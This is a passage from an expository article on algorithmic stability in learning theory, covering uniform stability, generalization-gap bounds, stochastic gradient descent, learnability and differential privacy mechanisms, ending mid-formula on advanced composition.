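# Algorithmic stability as a common basis for privacy, generalization and robustness

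## Learning algorithms and small changes to their input

Algorithmic stability means that a small change to an algorithm's input causes only a small change in its output. In learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs draw general rules from examples, the input is a dataset and the output is a model. Researchers use precise versions of the property to limit overfitting (a model's tendency to do better on its training examples than on new ones), protect the people whose data went into a model, keep repeated analyses of one dataset valid, and bound the damage that corrupted data can do. These versions differ in detail, and a theorem about one may not hold for another.

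### Records, loss and error

A dataset S is a list of n records. A record might be a patient's measurements together with a diagnosis. A learning algorithm A maps S to a model A(S), which is a function from inputs to predictions. Many algorithms also use random bits, for instance to shuffle the records before training. The map then takes the string of bits r as a second argument, and a single dataset yields a probability distribution over models.

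The theory usually assumes that the n records are independent draws from an unknown probability distribution D, which represents the population. A loss function assigns a number to a model's performance on one record, such as 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. The training error is the model's average loss on the n records of S. The true error is its expected loss on a new record from D. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. Nobody can compute the true error directly because D is unknown, so the training error is informative only if there is some reason to think the gap is small.

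Training error is sometimes a poor estimate of true error. *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) gives the example of a rule that predicts the most common label among the training records within distance r of a new input. If r is smaller than the distance between any two training records, the only training record within r of each one is itself, so the training error is zero whatever the true error is. The leave-one-out error is a better estimate. It is computed by leaving out each record in turn, training on the other n − 1, testing on the omitted record, and averaging the results.

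Taking the mean of n numbers in [0,1] is one of the simplest learning algorithms. The model is the mean itself, which serves as the prediction for the next draw, and squared error is a natural loss. If D has variance σ², the expected training error is σ²(1 − 1/n) and the expected true error is σ²(1 + 1/n), so the gap averages 2σ²/n. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, written as 0s and 1s, the expected training error is 0.2475 and the expected true error is 0.2525. The gap arises because each record shifts the mean slightly towards itself.

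### The general form of a stability condition

Most stability conditions have the same shape. Choose a distance between inputs and a distance between outputs. The algorithm is stable with constant c if, for all pairs of inputs S and S′,

distance(A(S), A(S′)) ≤ c × distance(S, S′).

An algorithm satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant c if inputs within distance d of each other give outputs within c times d. The usual distance between two datasets of the same size is the number of records in which they differ, and datasets that differ in one record are called neighbouring. It is enough to check that neighbouring datasets give outputs at most c apart, because a change of k records is a chain of k single changes, so by the triangle inequality it moves the output by at most k times c.

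Replacing the number x with x′ moves the mean by (x′ − x)/n, which is at most 1/n in size when both numbers lie in [0,1], so c = 1/n. If 100 numbers average 0.40, for example, replacing a 0 with a 1 raises the average to 0.41, the largest change a single replacement can make. No other statistic that equals 0 when every record is 0 and 1 when every record is 1 can have a smaller c. Changing the records from all 0s to all 1s takes n single replacements, which together move the output by 1, so at least one of them must move it by 1/n or more.

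Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) make the same point about randomized algorithms in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. If neighbouring datasets give output distributions much closer than 1/n, then all datasets of size n give nearly the same distribution, and the output is useless as a statistic. In the extreme case, an algorithm ignores its data and always prints the same thing, which gives c = 0. A stability constant therefore means little without a measure of the algorithm's accuracy.

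The bound of 1/n depends on the range of the numbers. If the records can be any real numbers, changing one can move the mean by any amount. For example, replacing a 0 with 99,960 in the same 100 numbers, which sum to 40, raises the mean from 0.40 to 1,000. No finite c bounds the possible change, even though the formula and n are the same. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) include the range in their definition of a statistical query, which is the average of a function with values in [0,1]. An analyst with unbounded data can also limit the range by clipping every number to a fixed interval, but this introduces a bias when values lie outside the interval.

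### Four choices

Turning the general form into a definition requires deciding what changes in the input, whether the bound must hold in the worst case or only on average, whether the algorithm may use randomness, and how to compare two outputs.

The most common change is to replace or remove one record. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, remove a record, and observe that if removal changes the loss by at most β, replacement changes it by at most 2β. In other definitions, an adversary replaces a fraction η of the records, or the entire dataset is drawn again from D. The fraction of heads in 100 coin tosses changes by at most 0.01 if one toss is replaced and by at most 0.05 if five are, while the fractions in two fresh samples typically differ by about 0.07. Counting differing records is pointless for fresh samples, since all of them may differ; the samples are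 alike only in coming from the same D. Other conditions keep the training data fixed and perturb the test input, which the trained model makes a prediction about. These conditions measure the stability of the model rather than the learning algorithm. A model that labels a number "high" if it exceeds 0.40 gives different answers for 0.399 and 0.401, however stable the algorithm that produced the threshold.

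Whether the bound is worst-case or average can matter as much as its size. Bousquet and Elisseeff define hypothesis stability as a bound on the average change in loss over datasets and test points, and uniform stability as a bound on the change for every dataset, record and test point. The mean of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ has only an average bound. Replacing one draw with a fresh one moves the mean by about 1.13σ/n on average, but the change can be arbitrarily large. An average bound is adequate against random variation in sampling, but it is a poor defence against an attacker, who will choose the worst replacement available, and offers little to a person whose record is very unusual.

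Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only deterministic algorithms. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) extend the definitions to randomized ones in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*. A change in a randomized algorithm's output can be defined in more than one way. One is to fix the random bits, run the algorithm on both inputs and compare the two models. Another is to compare the two distributions over models, which is a much stricter test for a deterministic algorithm. Means of 0.40 and 0.41 are close as numbers, but as distributions each puts all its probability on a different point, so they are as far apart as distributions can be. Differential privacy is a condition on output distributions, so it excludes every deterministic algorithm except the constant ones, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) note in the journal version of their paper. Adding random noise to the mean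 makes the distributions overlap.

Smith (2017) remarks in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that different notions of stability correspond, roughly, to different measures of distance between outputs. If the output is a number, the absolute difference is enough. If it is a model, comparing losses is often more useful. For example, replacing one of n numbers in [0,1] changes their mean by at most 1/n, and changes the mean's squared error at any test point in [0,1] by at most 2/n. Distributions need other measures.

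### Distances between output distributions

Suppose an algorithm prints either "yes" or "no". On dataset S it prints "yes" with probability p, and on S′ with probability q.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If there are only two outcomes, and one of them has probability p under the first distribution and q under the second, the distance is |p − q|. This distance determines how well an observer can guess which of two datasets the algorithm ran on. If a fair coin picks the dataset and the observer sees one output, the best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − q|/2.

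The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged under one of the distributions. Here it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Exchanging p and q generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a distance in the strict sense.

The ratio e^ε is the largest factor by which the probability of any single outcome differs between the two distributions, in either direction.

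In randomized response, an old survey technique, respondents answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question truthfully with probability ¾ and falsely with probability ¼. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 0.25. For either reply, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so ε = ln 3. An observer with no other information guesses a respondent's true answer correctly three times in four. The table compares this pair of probabilities with two other pairs.

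| p and q | Total variation | KL divergence | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

Total variation is 0.01 both when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.50 and when they are 0.01 and 0. In the first case neither reply reveals much about the dataset, but in the second a "yes", though rare, proves that the dataset was S. (The KL divergence for the second pair is infinite, but falls to about 0.01 if p and q are exchanged.) Dwork and colleagues explain why they measure privacy by the ratio of probabilities with the example of an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record and its position in the dataset. Its output distributions on neighbouring datasets are only 1/n apart in total variation, yet every run exposes somebody's data. Many definitions add a small allowance δ to the bound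 on the ratio, which permits rare exceptions.

Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, point out that the KL divergence and the logarithm of the maximum ratio are Rényi divergences of orders 1 and infinity. Stability definitions that use the same distance can still differ. "TV-stability", for example, has at least three meanings in the literature. Bassily and colleagues use the worst-case total variation distance between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. Moran and colleagues average, over samples, the distance between the output distribution and a reference distribution that may depend on D but not on the sample. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) uses the average distance between the output distributions on two independent samples.

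### Origins

The link between sensitivity and error estimates dates from the 1970s, and Bousquet and Elisseeff credit the first results to Rogers, Devroye and Wagner. In *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (1979), Devroye and Wagner studied rules that use only the k training records nearest to a new input. Their other paper of that year, on potential function rules, contains a lemma for any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the records. It bounds the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the true error by 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that dropping one record changes the decision. For a nearest-neighbour rule, dropping a record matters only if it is among the k nearest, which has probability k/n. With k = 5 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.0155, so the root-mean-square difference is at most about 0.12. This bound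 is loose, but it holds for every distribution D. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability and used it to derive much sharper bounds for support vector machines and other regularized methods, which add a penalty on complex models to the training error. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith came to the subject from statistical databases, where the aim was to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. They called their condition ε-indistinguishability in their 2006 paper, and in the journal version they credit Michael Schroeder with the name "differential privacy".

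The main notions of stability sort by the four choices as follows.

| Notion | What changes | How outputs are compared | Worst case or average | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | One training record | Loss at a new test point | Average over datasets and test points | None in the original definition |
| Uniform stability (γ) | One training record | Loss at every test point | Worst case | Optional |
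| Differential privacy (ε, δ) | One record | e^ε ratio between distributions, plus δ | Worst case | Necessary, unless the output is constant |
| TV-stability, one-record form | One record | Total variation distance | Worst case | Necessary for any useful bound, unless the output is constant |
| TV-stability, fresh-sample form | The whole sample | Total variation distance | Average over pairs of samples | Optional |
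| Replicability (ρ) | The whole sample | Identical or not | Probability over samples and bits, for every D | Optional; both runs share the same bits |
| Robustness to a corruption fraction (η) | A fraction η of the records | Distance of the estimate from the true value | Worst case over replacements | Optional |
| Robustness certificate | Training data or a test input | Same prediction or not | Worst case over permitted changes | Optional |

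## Uniform stability and the gap between training and test error

A model's training error is a fair estimate of its true error only if the model would have done about as well on its training records without training on them. Replace-one stability measures how much the model's error on a record changes when that record is replaced in the training set, and on average this change equals the generalization gap.

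### The replace-one identity

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be n independent draws from D, let z′ be one further draw, and let Sⁱ be the dataset S with z′ in place of zᵢ. Write ℓ(A(S), z) for the loss of the model A(S) on the record z. The on-average replace-one stability of A is

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

Both losses are evaluated on the same record, z′, which was in the training data for A(Sⁱ) but not for A(S). The proof that this quantity equals the expected generalization gap has three steps.

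1. The record z′ is independent of S, so the expected true error is E[ℓ(A(S), z′)].
2. The expected training error is the average of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] over the n positions i.
3. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns S into Sⁱ and zᵢ into z′, so E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

Subtracting the training error from the true error gives the identity above. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove it for deterministic algorithms that ignore the order of the records. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses the same swap for randomized algorithms. For the mean of 100 coin tosses, both sides of the identity equal 0.005.

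The identity holds for any number of model parameters, but only if the new records come from the same distribution as the training records. Otherwise step 3 fails, and stability does not bound the error.

Uniform stability (γ) replaces the average with a worst case: for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every record z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ.

Each term of the identity then lies between −γ and γ, and so does the expected gap. The bound can be loose. For the mean of 100 numbers in [0,1], γ is about 0.02, which is four times the expected gap when the numbers are coin tosses. But uniform stability can be checked without knowing D, whereas on-average stability depends on D.

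If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, changing one training record can change a deterministic classifier's loss on an example only by 0 or 1, so γ is 1 unless the classifier's predictions don't depend on the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by working with classifiers that compute a real-valued score and take its sign as the label. They replace the 0–1 loss with one that is 1 when the score has the wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves from zero to a chosen margin on the correct side. If one record moves any score by at most β, the new loss moves by at most β divided by the margin.

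### Regularized convex learning

Let a model be a vector of parameters w. Suppose that the loss f(w; z) is convex in w, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and that it satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L. Regularized learning picks the w that minimizes

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty makes F_S λ-strongly convex, so it rises from its minimum at least as fast as a parabola. If w is the minimizer, then F_S(v) ≥ F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖² for every vector v.

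Now let S and S′ differ in one record, zᵢ in S and z′ in S′. Let w and w′ be the two minimizers and d the distance between them. Applying the inequality to each objective gives

F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)d² and F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)d².

When the two are added, the penalties and the n − 1 shared records cancel, leaving

(1/n)[f(w′; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ) + f(w; z′) − f(w′; z′)] ≥ λd².

Each of the two differences on the left is at most Ld, so 2Ld/n ≥ λd², and therefore d ≤ 2L/(λn). Moving the parameters by d changes the loss at any point by at most Ld, so

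γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for support vector machines and similar methods is the same after a change of notation. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) use strong convexity at only one of the two minimizers and get a bound of 4L²/(λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, γ is at most 2/1,000 = 0.002. The expected true error is then at most 0.002 above the expected training error, regardless of how many entries w has.

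The penalty that provides this stability also pulls w away from the vector that fits best. If that vector has length at most B, the penalty adds at most λB²/2 to the expected error. The expected true error therefore exceeds the best possible by at most λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn), which for B = 1 in the example is 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007. The sum is smallest at λ = 2L/(B√n), where each term equals LB/√n. This choice of λ gives a γ of order 1/√n, although a larger penalty could reduce γ to order 1/n.

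### Stochastic gradient descent

Most people who train large models use stochastic gradient descent instead of computing an exact minimizer. This method repeatedly picks a training record at random and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that record. Hardt and colleagues proved that this procedure is itself stable when the loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth (its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved).

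They imagine two runs on neighbouring datasets, with the same starting point and the same random choice of positions. At most steps both runs use the same record. For a convex loss and a step size αₜ of at most 2/β, such a step can't increase the distance between the two parameter vectors. With probability 1/n, the step falls on the position where the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most αₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL. The expected distance after T steps is at most (2L/n) Σαₜ, which gives

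γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σαₜ,

where γ bounds the change in loss averaged over the random choices. With L = 1 and n = 100,000, one pass over the data at a step size of 0.001 gives 0.002, and ten passes give 0.02. If the loss is also λ-strongly convex, every step shrinks the existing distance, and at a constant step size of at most 1/β the bound is 2L²/(λn) for any number of steps. This is the same as for the exact minimizer.

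Without convexity, a step on a shared record can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αₜβ, so an early difference can compound. Hardt and colleagues still get a bound by shrinking the step sizes so that αₜ ≤ c/t. The run typically takes many steps before it first uses the changed record, and by then the steps are small. For losses in [0,1], γ is at most of order T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n.

With L = β = c = 1, n = 100,000 and a million steps, the full non-convex bound is about 0.028, compared with 0.0003 for a convex loss with the same steps. If β is 10 instead, the non-convex bound is about 3.3, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. The theorem also excludes constant step sizes. It is weak evidence about neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A network that memorizes its training data has a gap equal to its true error, however well it generalizes.

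### Why a bound in expectation is not enough

The expected gap is an average over all possible datasets, but an analyst has only one. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and no two inputs coincide. A learner stores the training examples and predicts 1 on every other input. On the stored inputs, it predicts every label correctly if the first training label is 1 and every label incorrectly if it is 0. The true error is always ½, and the training error is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected gap is therefore zero, so on-average replace-one stability is perfect, but the actual gap is always ½ in size.

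This learner is not uniformly stable, since changing the first label completely changes its output. But even for a uniformly stable algorithm, the bound |E[gap]| ≤ γ doesn't limit how often large gaps occur. The gap can be negative, so Markov's inequality, the usual way to turn a bound on an expectation into a bound on a probability, doesn't apply.

Rare failures matter most when an algorithm runs many times. Practitioners often try many settings and keep the one with the lowest training error, as Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. For the bounds on 1,000 settings to all hold with 95% confidence, it is enough that each bound fails with probability at most δ = 0.00005. A bound that grows like √(1/δ) then includes a factor of about 141, compared with about 9.9 for one that grows like ln(1/δ).

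### The high-probability bound, 2002 to 2026

For a loss in [0,1], replacing one record changes the true error by at most γ and the training error by at most γ + 1/n, where 1/n allows for the replaced record itself. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality states that a function of n independent inputs, none of which can change it by more than c, exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Bousquet and Elisseeff used it in 2002 to get a bound which, in terms of γ, is

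gap ≤ γ + γ√(2n ln(1/δ)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is ordinary sampling error, which is present even when the algorithm ignores its data. The middle term is small when γ is about 1/n, but at γ = 1/√n it equals √(2 ln(1/δ)), which does not shrink as n grows. This is a problem because regularized learning and gradient descent typically do best at that level of stability.

*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shows that the gap is close to an average of nearly uncorrelated terms. For each i, retrain with a fresh record in place of zᵢ, and let gᵢ be the new model's true error minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh record. The average of the gᵢ is within 2γ of the gap. Each gᵢ has mean zero once the other records are fixed, because the retrained model was not trained on zᵢ. Another record zⱼ affects gᵢ only through training,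 by at most 2γ. Together, these facts limit the expected product of gᵢ and gⱼ to 4γ². The 2002 argument does not use this limit and would give the same bound if the gᵢ were all identical.

Expanding the square of the average gives fewer than n² cross terms of at most 4γ² and n squares of at most 1, so the mean square is at most 4γ² + 1/n. Allowing for the 2γ discrepancy, the mean squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. Feldman and Vondrák (2018) had proved this bound in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. It suggested that instability actually adds a term of order γ to the gap, with no factor of √n, but a bound on the mean square controls rare events only weakly.

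Their high-probability bound in the same paper had a stability term of order √(γ log(1/δ)). The proof uses an idea from differential privacy. The algorithm is run on many independent datasets, and a randomized rule that is itself stable selects a run with nearly the largest gap. Stability keeps the expected gap of the selected run small, so the largest gap must be small too.

In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák proved a bound with a term linear in γ, up to logarithms, by repeatedly reducing the problem to smaller datasets. This took about log n rounds, which left a factor of log n in the bound. Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and removed one of the logarithms, but they also summed over log n scales, so a factor of log n remained. They asked whether it could be removed.

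It could. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most of order

γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

The proof starts with the case where every record is a fair coin toss and bounds all the interactions at once instead of scale by scale. It then extends the result to arbitrary records by pairing each one with an independent copy and choosing between the two with a coin toss.

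The table compares the stability terms at n = 10,000 and γ = 1/√n = 0.01, leaving out constants and factors that depend only on δ. The sampling term is 0.01 in every row.

| Date | Source | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 1 |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrák | √(γ log(1/δ)) | 0.1 |
| February 2019 | Feldman and Vondrák | γ log n log(n/δ) | 0.85 |
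| October 2019 | Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.09 |
| August 2026 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/δ) | 0.01 |

So the stability term falls from 1, which guarantees nothing, to the size of the sampling error. The February 2019 bound has a better rate than the 2018 bound, but at this n its logarithms still outweigh the gain.

The August theorem bounds the p-th moment of the gap by 33pγ + √(2p/n), and these constants are large. For n = 10,000 and γ = 1/√n, setting p = ln(1/δ) and applying Markov's inequality to the p-th power bounds the gap by about 4.2 at δ = 0.01. The 2002 bound gives 3.1, and both are vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1 for a loss in [0,1]. If γ remains 1/√n as n grows, the new bound falls below 1 at around 180,000 records, while the old one never does. At n = 10,000, the cruder mean-square bound is better than either, since combining it with Chebyshev's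 inequality shows that the gap is below 0.43 with probability 99%.

### Why the rate cannot improve

The sampling term is unavoidable, since even a fixed model's training error fluctuates by about 1/√n. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) showed that the γ term is unavoidable too, by constructing an algorithm whose gap is of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability. Whether γ had to be multiplied by log(1/δ) remained open. Bousquet and colleagues had an example with the required tail, but it used functions whose range grows with n, which cannot come from a learner with a bounded loss.

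Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed such a learner. Each record has a huge number of features, each an independent random sign. The learner sums each feature's signs over the training records, and if the sum passes a high threshold, it gives the feature a weight that rises gradually with the sum, up to order γp. Replacing one record changes every sum by at most 2, so it changes every weight by at most γ, however many features there are. Any particular feature almost never passes the threshold, but there are enough features that one does with probability at least about e^(−p). That feature looks informative in the training data but is random in the population, so the gap is of order γp. Setting p = log(1/δ) gives the missing factor, and a single learner achieves it at every confidence level down to a δ exponentially small in n.

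The number of features is typically exponential in n, so this is a worst case and not a model of practice. It rules out a better theorem based on uniform stability and bounded loss alone. Dewasurendra notes that a sharper guarantee for a particular optimizer has to use an additional property, such as curvature or how stability depends on the data.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026) proves its own matching upper and lower bounds and extends the upper bound to gradients and randomized algorithms. It also settles a related question about strongly convex losses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had shown that, with probability 1 − δ, the minimizer's true error is within 4L²/(δλn) of the best possible, and suspected that log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ. Later work proved this up to a factor of log n, which the November paper removes. At δ = 0.01, replacing 1/δ with log(1/δ)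 reduces the factor from 100 to 4.6.

### Stability as a condition for learnability

All these results assume that an algorithm is stable and bound its gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked whether, conversely, every learnable problem has a stable algorithm that learns it. They worked in Vladimir Vapnik's general setting, which covers classification, regression, clustering and other problems. A problem in this setting consists of a set of hypotheses and a bounded loss. It is learnable if some rule's expected true error approaches the best possible as n grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution D.

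The classical characterization of learnability for classification and regression uses uniform convergence, not stability. A problem is learnable exactly when the training errors of all hypotheses approach their true errors together as the sample grows, and in that case minimizing the training error is enough to learn it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this answer fails in the general setting. In their example, the task is to locate the centre of a distribution in a very high-dimensional space when each record reveals only a random half of a point's coordinates. The loss is the distance from the guess to the point, counting only the revealed coordinates. Suppose the point is always the origin. With 10 records and more than 1,024 coordinates, the chance that some coordinate is hidden in every record is above 63%. A guess one unit away along that coordinate has a training error of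 0 and a true error of ½. In infinitely many dimensions, such a coordinate exists for every sample size. After a slight change to the loss, the only minimizer of the training error has a true error of at least ½, although the origin's is at most 0.01. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and letting λ shrink slowly as n grows solves the problem, because the bound 2L²/(λn) doesn't depend on the dimension.

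They prove that a problem is learnable if and only if it has a stable rule that asymptotically minimizes the training error. Stability alone is not enough, because a rule that ignores its data is stable but can have a large error. The two conditions together suffice. Stability makes the expected true error close to the expected training error, which the second condition makes close to the expected minimum training error over all hypotheses, and this is no larger than the best true error.

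The replace-one stability in this theorem is weaker than uniform stability (γ) because it averages the change in loss over the n positions in the dataset. The other direction of the proof shows why it uses an average. Suppose a rule that learns the problem is run on only k of the n records. Replacing an unused record has no effect, so for a loss in [0,1] the average change is at most k/n. The rule works for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the records in S, so if k grows slowly enough with n, its training error on all of S approaches the minimum. With k = 10 and n = 10,000, the average change is at most 0.001, but replacing one of the ten records in use could change the loss by 1. A learnable problem therefore always has a rule that is stable on average, but the theorem doesn't imply that every successful rule is stable, or that any of them is uniformly stable.

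## Differential privacy as stability of the output distribution

Uniform stability (γ) limits how much one record can change a model's losses, but a model can reveal a record even if that record barely affects the losses. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record on anything that can be computed from the output.

### The definition

A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set O of outputs,

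Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities are only over the algorithm's random bits, so the records don't have to be a random sample. The inequality also holds with S and S′ exchanged, since they can be any neighbouring pair. The guarantee is called pure when δ = 0. An algorithm that publishes one record chosen at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

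Some authors, including Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), call two datasets neighbouring if one consists of the other plus one record. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so a pure guarantee of ε under this definition gives 2ε for replacement.

### What an observer can infer

Suppose an observer knows every record except one, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the observer's odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two possible datasets. Pure ε-differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The observer's confidence can therefore rise from 50% to at most 62% if ε = 0.5, 73% if ε = 1, and 99.3% if ε = 5. These limits hold whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power they have.

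Removing names from a dataset gives no such guarantee. Fioretto and colleagues describe how a Massachusetts agency released state employees' medical records in the 1990s without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and matched it to the medical records by sex, date of birth and zip code. Six people in the city had Governor William Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code, so she could identify his records.

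Differential privacy does not stop people from learning about an individual through facts about the population. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have affected him even if he had not taken part. The definition also offers no protection against anyone who holds or steals the raw data.

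The size of ε is therefore crucial to any claim of privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau use differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it hard to assess vendors' promises, for example that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the data. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

### Adding noise to a number

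The simplest private algorithm is the Laplace mechanism, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006. It computes a number and adds random noise x with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b). The scale b is Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that the number can change when one record is replaced.

For the mean of 100 numbers in [0,1], Δ = 0.01, so ε = 0.5 requires b = 0.02. If the mean is m on S and m′ on S′, the ratio of the two densities at a published value r is

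e^((|r − m′| − |r − m|)/b) ≤ e^(|m − m′|/b) ≤ e^ε,

by the triangle inequality. Suppose the two means are 0.40 and 0.41. Any published value above 0.41 is 1.65 times as likely if the true mean is 0.41, any value below 0.40 is 1.65 times as likely if it is 0.40, and 0.405 is equally likely either way.

The noise exceeds t in size with probability e^(−t/b), so its size is below 0.06 with 95% probability. Its standard deviation is 0.028, compared with 0.05 for the sampling error in the mean of 100 fair coin tosses. With 10,000 tosses, the two standard deviations fall to 0.00028 and 0.005. The noise shrinks like 1/n and the sampling error like 1/√n, so privacy reduces the accuracy of a single average of a large sample very little.

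Gaussian noise is better for publishing many numbers at once. If one record can move each of d averages by 1/n, the changes add up to d/n, but the vector of changes has length √d/n. Laplace noise has to scale with the sum, while Gaussian noise only has to scale with the length. For ε up to 1, Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if its standard deviation is √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) times the length, divided by ε. For 1,000 averages over 10,000 records, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation of the noise in each average is 0.28 for Laplace and 0.034 for Gaussian.

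### Choosing from a list

Sometimes the output is a choice, such as the most common diagnosis in a clinic, and adding noise to it makes no sense. The exponential mechanism gives each option y a score u(S, y) and picks y with probability proportional to

e^(ε u(S, y)/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that replacing one record can change any score. A replacement changes each of these weights by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and their sum by at most the same factor, so it changes each option's probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

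Suppose the scores are the numbers of patients with each diagnosis, so that Δ = 1, and let ε = 0.5. If the counts are 50, 30 and 20, the mechanism picks the most common diagnosis with probability 99.3%. If they are 35, 33 and 32, the probability is only 48%, but a wrong choice matters less because the counts are close. The probability of choosing an option that scores at least c below the best is at most e^(−εc/2) times the number of options. With 1,000 possible diagnoses, the chosen one therefore has at most 46 fewer patients than the most common one, with probability at least 99%. An error of 46 patients is small in a hospital with 10,000, but it makes the guarantee useless in a clinic with 50.

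### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Three rules make it possible to build complicated private algorithms out of simple ones.

Post-processing preserves differential privacy. If A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is g(A(S)) for any function g, possibly randomized, that does not use the data again. When g is deterministic, g(A(S)) falls in a set O exactly when A(S) falls in the set of outputs that g maps into O, and the definition's bound already applies to that set. A randomized g is a random choice among deterministic functions, and averaging over that choice preserves the bound. An agency can therefore replace a noisy count of −3 with 0 without weakening the privacy guarantee.

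Differential privacy has a simple composition rule. If k algorithms run on the same data and the i-th is (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differentially private, then publishing all their outputs is (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-differentially private. For two algorithms with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0 and independent randomness, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the individual probabilities, so the factors e^(ε₁) and e^(ε₂) multiply to give e^(ε₁+ε₂). The rule also holds when an analyst chooses each algorithm after seeing the earlier outputs.

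Exact statistics have no comparable rule. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, a firm with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires one more person and announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000.

Adding up the εᵢ is often too pessimistic. At each step, the logarithm of the probability ratio varies with the output. It can be as large as ε but averages at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about ε² for small ε. The fluctuations partly cancel, so their sum grows like √k. The advanced composition theorem states that k algorithms, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, together satisfy the definition with

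ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1) and δ_total = kδ + δ′,

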